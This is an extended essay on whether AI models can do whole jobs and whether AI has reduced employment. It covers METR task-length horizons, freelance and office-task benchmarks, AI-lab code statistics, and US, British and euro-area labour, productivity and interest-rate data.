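Unlike a chess computer or a calculator, a general language model can attempt mathematics, medicine and forecasting without being rebuilt for each. Astra was tested on mathematics, games, computer use and science, but the public evidence on the unreleased models is almost entirely mathematical. Anthropic and OpenAI could fill this gap by running the same weights, in one harness, on unfamiliar tasks from many fields and publishing both the failures and the successes. Until they do, someone who requires AGI to be one system has more evidence about Astra, which people outside OpenAI can test, than about the stronger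 models behind the most famous proofs.

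## Can the models do whole jobs?

OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work", so the proofs and diagnoses count towards it only if the same systems can also do the things people get paid for. Nearly all the evidence on this is about individual tasks, and a job involves much more. Drafting a lease from a clear brief is one task, but a property lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the brief is wrong, and remember what the other side promised months earlier. Even if a model could do all of that, a firm might not use it in place of the lawyer, because the firm would also consider the price, how much checking the work needs and who pays for mistakes.

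In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He says that Anthropic's newest models have "almost" reached it. He adds that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The model usually finishes several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours.

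METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips without changing what the program does, which takes programmers about eight hours. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

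P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of completing it.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is 1/2.
- β (beta) sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is an old model but a convenient example. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared these figures with those of earlier models. With β at about 0.81, the curve passes through both points and gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but work such as payroll, which has to be right every month, requires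 that kind of reliability.

### A work week, give or take

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the full title they describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). This is presumably the 50% horizon, and it is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

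The 40 hours is a rough figure, since METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. In the previous version, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced in January, METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The best models were completing most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to tell those models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 literally. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

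The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

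METR denies that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. Its task times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project than to those of an employee who knows it well. It expects horizons in other fields to differ enormously. Its tasks are also "cleaner" than most work, because they have precise instructions and a program can score the result.

A long job can consist of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a bookkeeper's year is made up of short tasks too, so a model wouldn't need a one-year horizon to do most of it. A year spent turning round a failing school is closer to a single long task, and no one has a suite of tasks like that for testing models.

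The update includes open-ended tasks, where the work is less clean. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to fit a reliable trend.

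### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Both companies have published figures on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

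Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons for real work. According to Faisal, the horizons are about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on a measure that doesn't describe real work.

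The gap is large enough to matter, but 80% success is a demanding level for this kind of data. If one request in five was impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, even a perfect worker would struggle to reach 80% on tasks of any length. METR removes such tasks from its suite, which an office can't do. Naam's critics have raised the same objection. The 46% figure looks much better than 16 minutes partly because it is close to the 50% level. A horizon is incomplete without its percentage.

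### Errors over many steps

Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole project is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. To get the whole project right 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

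Sceptics often cite this calculation, but it is too pessimistic about agents that can see their own mistakes. An agent that makes five errors in a hundred steps but catches and repairs four of them is in effect 99% reliable per step, which raises its chance of finishing the job from 36% to 82%. Mistakes are easy to catch in programming, because a crash shows the agent that something is wrong, but a bad marketing plan gives no such signal.

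Errors also aren't independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, all the failed steps would fall in the same 5% of projects, and the agent would complete the other 95%. An employer could still use the agent if someone knew in advance which projects not to give it. Rerunning it on the failed projects wouldn't help, because it would fail them again.

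METR's fitted curve gives GPT-5 an 80% chance of success on a 25-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. If the model had made fatal errors at a constant rate, its chance of success would have halved with every extra 137 minutes, falling to 80% at 44 minutes and 9% at eight hours. The fitted curve is flatter, which makes sense if some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy.

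Dependence between steps can also make the outcome worse than the simple sum suggests. A wrong assumption at step 3 may ruin everything after it even though each later step looks fine, as commonly happens in human projects too.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

In autumn 2025, two new tests of paid work produced very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI took self-contained tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model did at least as well as the expert on nearly half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best agent did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5% of the projects.

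The projects on the Remote Labor Index are much larger, averaging about 25 hours and $580 each. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total and representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. They include architecture, video animation and game development, so an agent has to use professional software and deliver working files. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the agent's work.

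The newest scores are far higher than last year's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the top figure as 16.1%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which may well score higher. Part of the increase comes from a better setup, which gives the agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and adds a second agent to criticise its work. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

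The percentage doesn't show how close some of the failed projects came. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's model of the ring was much better than those of earlier systems, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that would have satisfied a client who looked no further, but its 3D model was malformed and didn't match the picture.

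The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to agree with human evaluators on older models, but the judge missed many of the flaws in newer models' work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human share. Checking a 3D model means opening it in the right program and inspecting the geometry, which agents do poorly.

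Success on the index also doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. So researchers can't calculate a time horizon for the index or use METR's doubling time to predict when agents will be able to do this work.

Neither test covers a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job. GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues criticize this, but it is the right way to sample "most economically valuable work."

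*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest sample. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how models did on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Models improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few. The sample includes only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so it doesn't measure how much of a nurse's or an electrician's work models still can't do.

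### A day at the computer

Many office jobs consist largely of moving information between programs. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate a computer as an office worker does. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Speed therefore improved more than the score did. Astra still fails more than one task in four, and a person who failed that often when handling customer records would need constant supervision.

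A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, comes closer to testing a whole job. It gives agents simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

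If days were independent, Fable's chance of succeeding five days in a row would be 0.696⁵, or about 16%. People have bad days too, so this isn't evidence that an employee would do better on the same test. But the simulation doesn't carry the problems from a failed day into the next one, when someone in a real job would have to fix them.

### Epoch AI tries to replace itself

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, whose standard it knows well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results as it would judge an employee's.

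*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round, which included newer models, met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmarks.

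The average could be 82% with no task up to standard because the percentage measures how much of a marking scheme the work satisfies, and a report can satisfy most of the scheme while missing the main finding. Models had trouble picking out the key results. They also stuck with their first attempt, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

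Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the people who wrote the standard may be inclined to think their own work is hard to replace. A firm with lower standards or more routine work might have judged Fable 5.2 able to do the job. Still, this is the kind of work language models ought to do well, because it is digital, mostly written and largely about AI.

### What Anthropic's figures count

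In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The first figure is a share of code. It doesn't show who decided what to build, rejected early versions or took responsibility when the system failed, and Anthropic says its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. The amount of code also isn't a good measure of how much gets done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the pace of progress doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,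 gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is far below 45.

The 26% comes closer to measuring a job, since leading a piece of research takes more than typing. But Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. That is a reason for caution, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was accurate on older models but overrated new ones. A judge with that bias would exaggerate both the rise from February to August and the final figure. Anthropic could settle this by having outside researchers rate a sample of the same work.

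OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The companies that know most about these models seem to have given them a large part of many jobs, but no whole jobs.

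### Getting the work

On some work, models don't yet have the price advantage expected of machines. The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 per freelance project for Fable 5, compared with an average professional fee of about $580, but only 15.8% of the results were acceptable. If every project used its full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, and the client would still have to pay someone to find it among the six or seven delivered. The cost will probably fall. With the same budget, a 50% success rate would reduce it to $300 per acceptable result.

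The cost of checking a model's work may be harder to reduce. A client can see at a glance whether a logo is ugly, but finding the fault in a floor plan takes someone who could have drawn it. If checking costs nearly as much as doing the work, a model has to be very reliable before it saves any money. A model that usually fails can still be worth using when checking costs almost nothing, as with code that either passes its tests or doesn't.

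People can lose work to models that can't do their whole job. No model can yet do a jeweller's job, but a freelance jeweller who has Fable make the first draft and fixes the prongs by hand may finish two rings in the time one used to take. If customers don't want twice as many rings, there is less work for other jewellers.

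## Has employment fallen across the economy?

According to official figures up to November 2026, the United States has not had economy-wide job loss, meaning a lasting fall in employment or rise in unemployment that can be traced to AI. A slightly smaller share of Americans has a job than when ChatGPT appeared, but there are plausible explanations that don't involve AI. Employment totals show only the net result of millions of people losing and finding work, so they don't show whether any particular worker who lost business found another job.

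### What would count

Layoffs are a poor guide to total employment. About five million Americans leave or lose a job in an ordinary month, and about as many start one. A firm that dismisses 1,000 people and hires 1,000 others can make the news without changing the total. Slower hiring can lower the total without any layoffs. If a tenth of a firm's staff quit or retire each year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5% a year. The mix of jobs can also change a great deal, with fewer clerks and more nurses, while the total stays the same.

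The definition includes the word "lasting" because most jobs lost in an ordinary recession come back within a few years. Tracing a loss to AI is harder, since no statistic records why an employer didn't create a job. So economists look for a pattern, such as larger losses in occupations where language models can do more of the work.

### The forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in an Axios interview that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). He also said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, and described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. The last of these deadlines is May 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet.

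The prediction about office jobs could come true without the one about unemployment. Suppose entry-level office jobs make up a tenth of all employment. Losing half of them would remove 5% of jobs, and if none of the workers who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 9%. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would have to replace many experienced workers too, or cause a slump in which other people lost their jobs.

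Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, warned that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such spike in June, July or August. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers if firms adopt it widely, but this forecast is hard to test because it is conditional and has no date.

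Many economists expected much smaller effects, at least for now. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, said in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that there didn't seem to be "major macroeconomic effects here". She added that people could still lose their jobs within five years, so she and Amodei disagree less about 2030 than about how soon to warn people. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, but "twice as fast and twice as hard". A survey he helped run found that most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth.

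### The United States in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The table compares that month's rates with those the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The recent rates are also from the Bureau, as reported in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

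| United States, people aged 16 and over | November 2022 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, as a share of the labour force | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| In work, as a share of the population | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| In work or looking for it, as a share of the population | 62.1% | 61.8% |

The labour force in the first row consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. Unemployment would reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, if about 17 million Americans were out of work and looking for a job, compared with 6.9 million in November.

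The share of people in work has fallen slightly, by the equivalent of about 1.7 million jobs. More than half of the fall comes from people who are neither working nor looking for work, and so aren't counted as unemployed. Some of them may have stopped looking after losing a job to AI. But the population has aged since 2022, and older people are less likely to work. Late 2022 is also a high starting point for the comparison, because unemployment was then close to its lowest level in half a century.

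A single month's figure is weak evidence in either direction. A month earlier the Bureau had put September's gain at 60,000 jobs, and it has now cut this to 3,000. The average gain from September to November was 47,000 jobs a month. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says that with almost no net immigration, this is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising. A few years ago, when immigration was higher, the same job growth would have left more people without work. Low immigration can therefore hide weak demand for workers, whatever its cause.

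The unemployment rate fell in November even though payrolls shrank. The two figures come from different surveys, so they can move in opposite directions, but the labour force also lost 178,000 people that month, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

### Productivity

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity, or output per hour worked, should be rising. Total hours worked grow at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If output grows by 3% a year and productivity by 2%, hours grow by about 1%. If AI raised productivity growth to 5% and customers still bought only 3% more each year, hours would fall by about 2% a year.

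American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 2.7% in 2024, according to the Bureau's March 2025 estimate. The increase fits the expectation that AI will raise output, but one strong year can have several causes, and many firms had seen no benefit from AI in early 2026. Rogelberg cites figures from the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies said they were getting nothing out of it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe the technology's use at work as "widespread but shallow". It has reached many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

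### Britain and the euro area

Unemployment rose much more in Britain than in the United States. The Office for National Statistics first estimated the British rate at 3.7% for the three months to November 2022 and 5.1% for the three months to October 2025. Over the same period, the share of people aged 16 to 64 in work fell from about 75.6% to about 75%. Eurostat first estimated euro area unemployment at 6.5% for November 2022 and 6.4% for October 2025.

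AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because British and French firms could buy the same models. Britain also made staff more expensive in April 2025 by raising the payroll tax on employers. Output per hour in Britain had hardly grown, though it would probably have risen if software had taken over the work of those who lost their jobs. These figures are a year older than the American ones, so they can't show the effect of 2026 models.

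### How totals hide losses

Millions of jobs can disappear while total employment rises. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) covers 306 American occupations from 1990 to 2018. The occupations that shrank lost the equivalent of 11.09 million full-time jobs, for many reasons besides automation. Over the same years, new kinds of work came to account for 32.37 million, nearly three times as many and about a fifth of all employment in 2018.

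Spread over 28 years, 11.09 million jobs is about 33,000 a month. A loss of that size would be hard to see in monthly totals that the Bureau may later revise by 57,000. It would still matter a great deal to the people who lost their jobs, since a typist out of work in one town gains nothing when another town gains a job for a web designer.

The paper's subtitle is *Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation*. If losses do come first, a fall in employment over the next year or two could be the start of a lasting decline or just the first part of an adjustment, and it would be too early to tell which. The historical ratio may also not hold. Earlier machines led to new work for people because there were things the machines couldn't do, but if a system could learn any new job as fast as a person, it could do the new work too.

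### How fast the mix of jobs is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for signs of disruption beneath the totals. It measures how far the mix of occupations has moved from a starting date, using what statisticians call a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|, summed over every occupation i

- sᵢ(0) is the share of workers in occupation i at the start, for instance in November 2022.
- sᵢ(t) is the share in the same occupation t months later.
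- The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise.
- The half is there because every worker who changes occupation adds to one share and takes away from another, and would otherwise count twice.

In a hypothetical economy with three occupations, clerks fall from 30% of workers to 24%, nurses rise from 30% to 33%, and builders rise from 40% to 43%. The changes of 6, 3 and 3 points add up to 12, and the index is half of that, or 6%. This means that 6 in every 100 workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

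The index misses job losses that are spread evenly across occupations. If that economy lost a tenth of its clerks, a tenth of its nurses and a tenth of its builders, the shares would stay the same and D would be zero. Unemployment figures would show such a loss, so it is worth using both. D also misses changes within an occupation, such as when a firm keeps its senior programmers and stops hiring junior ones. And it rises the same way whether people are losing their jobs or leaving for better ones.

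Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Over that period, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did at the same stage of the spread of computers and the internet. The Budget Lab's October 2025 report put the difference from the internet years at about one percentage point. But the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI probably didn't start it.

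The researchers also sorted jobs by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could speed up considerably. The proportion of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed steady, and the unemployed were no more likely than before to come from such jobs. An update in early 2026 again found no sign of major disruption, and people from exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. The researchers said their method could miss a small disruption but would clearly detect a widespread one.

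That seems right for the period they studied, but the update came before the models that can finish a week's work. The researchers also expected more risk from firms that rebuild whole processes around AI than from staff who consult a chatbot. In Anthropic's data, 77% of the tasks that business customers gave Claude through its programming interface were for automation, compared with about half of chatbot tasks.

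OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, gives another reason why exposure to AI may not lead to job losses. Lower costs can raise demand so much that an industry employs more people. OpenAI has an interest in not being blamed for unemployment, but the point is standard economics. It applies where customers buy much more of something when its price falls, which is more likely for some products, such as software, than for others.

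### Other causes of unemployment

Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose most among the workers AI could affect least. The American think tank EIG (2025) divided workers into five equal groups by their exposure to AI. Unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. If AI had been the main cause, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

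AI may still have raised unemployment among the most exposed workers. These workers tend to have more education, and a weak economy usually hits people with less education harder, so without AI, unemployment in the most exposed group might have risen by even less than 0.30 points. But the comparison does show that something other than AI was pushing unemployment up, and that it raised unemployment among the least exposed workers by more than the whole rise among the most exposed.

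Gimbel blames the weak job market on the after-effects of the post-pandemic hiring surge, the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, and political shocks such as tariffs and lower immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest figures to high interest rates and inflation. None of these causes rules out AI as another, and several could affect the same firm. A manager who would have hired three people in 2022 might hire none today because loans are expensive, sales are uncertain, and current staff get more done with Claude.

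Gimbel thinks the next big test will be a recession, because firms under pressure have more reason to automate. A recession would make the effect of AI harder to see at first, since unemployment would rise anyway. Clearer evidence would come afterwards, if output recovered but jobs in occupations exposed to AI did not.

### What interest rates suggest

Halperin looks for signs of transformative AI in the bond market. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI either to make the world vastly richer or to destroy it, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less money on offer, borrowers have to pay more for it. The standard formula is:

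r = ρ + σg

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it.
- σ (sigma) is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later.
- g is the expected rate of economic growth.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, the 10% growth in Amodei's scenario gives 11%, and "explosive" growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect growth that fast for decades or were badly wrong.

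The rate has since nearly doubled. Real Investment Advice (2026) gives it as 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government brought these bonds back in 2010. That is still nowhere near 11%. Put into the formula with the same values, it implies growth of about 2%, which is ordinary. (The 2022 rate would imply only 0.6%, so nobody should take the exact numbers literally.)

AI may not be responsible for much of the rise in real interest rates. In an interview for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Halperin attributes some of it to the big technology companies' borrowing and spending on data centres, now about 2% of the American economy each year. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after new tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News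 Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in four estimates of the long-run real rate on the days around important AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points on those days, while the overall trend was upwards.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found, surprisingly, that long-term bond yields fell around the releases of new AI models. The latest version of the paper covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the simplest model, this means that the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made them think an extreme outcome, such as extinction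 or boundless wealth, was slightly less likely.

Halperin takes the result to suggest that "the market on average has been disappointed" by new models. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around the releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. This counts against Halperin's reading, since it would be odd for the most impressive models to disappoint investors most, though investors may have disagreed with the forecasters.

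Good news about AI could also lower yields for other reasons. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue a lot and government spending only slightly, making it safer to lend to the American government. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of its debt. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

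Fear of mass unemployment could also push real interest rates down, if enough people responded by saving in safe government bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In models of this type, the gains go mainly to people who own shares in risky businesses, and everyone else expects to have less, so people who fear losing their salaries to AI have good reason to save.

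Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth shared across the economy. They are much weaker evidence about employment, because rates could be low whether investors are confident that little will change or worried that a lot will.

### What official bodies expect

In June 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI, according to Fortune. Christensen and Rudebusch describe a dispute among senior Federal Reserve officials over how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise productivity for a long time and push rates up, and he has already raised his long-run rate estimate slightly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, calls the technology "structurally disinflationary", which would leave room for lower rates. Both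 expect the economy to produce more, and neither argument requires jobs to have disappeared.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to affect particular occupations. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared the Bureau's projections with data on Claude use, and found that the Bureau expects slower growth until 2034 in occupations where Claude already does more of the work. The paper also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, about nine months after the warning from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Bureau projects that total employment will grow about 3% between 2024 and 2034. It made that projection in 2025 and generally assumes that technology will spread at its past pace, an assumption Amodei rejects.

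## Have young and exposed workers lost jobs to AI?

Since 2022, employment among young Americans has weakened in occupations where language models can do much of the work. Large firms are hiring fewer young workers for these jobs, while older workers have mostly kept theirs. Economists disagree about how large the change is nationally and how much of it AI caused.

### How researchers score exposure

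The best-known exposure scores come from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who published them in Science in 2024. They took the list of tasks that the US Department of Labor keeps for each occupation and sorted the tasks into three groups. Some tasks are directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot alone could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Others would need extra software built on a language model to save that much time. The rest are not exposed. In simplified form, an occupation's score is:

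score = d + ½ × s

- d is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed.
- s is the share that would need the extra software.

If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, of which 8 are directly exposed, 8 are exposed only with added software and so count half, and 4 are not exposed, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Software developers, bank tellers and receptionists score high, and cleaners and manual labourers score low.

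A high score doesn't by itself predict job losses. Anthropic publishes a different measure, based on what people ask Claude to do. It separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model.

### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure score.

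Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

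The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment in the other, so it can widen without anyone being out of work. For example, a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. Base pay has hardly changed in comparison. The fall is also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude for automation. Each additional standard deviation in an occupation's automation share was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth among its youngest workers, while the augmentation share made no clear difference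 to them. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would follow the way people use a chatbot.

Early versions of the study relied mainly on a comparison within firms, which measures changes in exposed jobs relative to other jobs at the same company. If a company loses a big customer and cuts all its staff by a tenth, the cut doesn't affect the result. This method showed a relative decline in employment of 13% for the most exposed young workers in data up to July 2025, and 16% a few months later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that with these controls for company-wide changes, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

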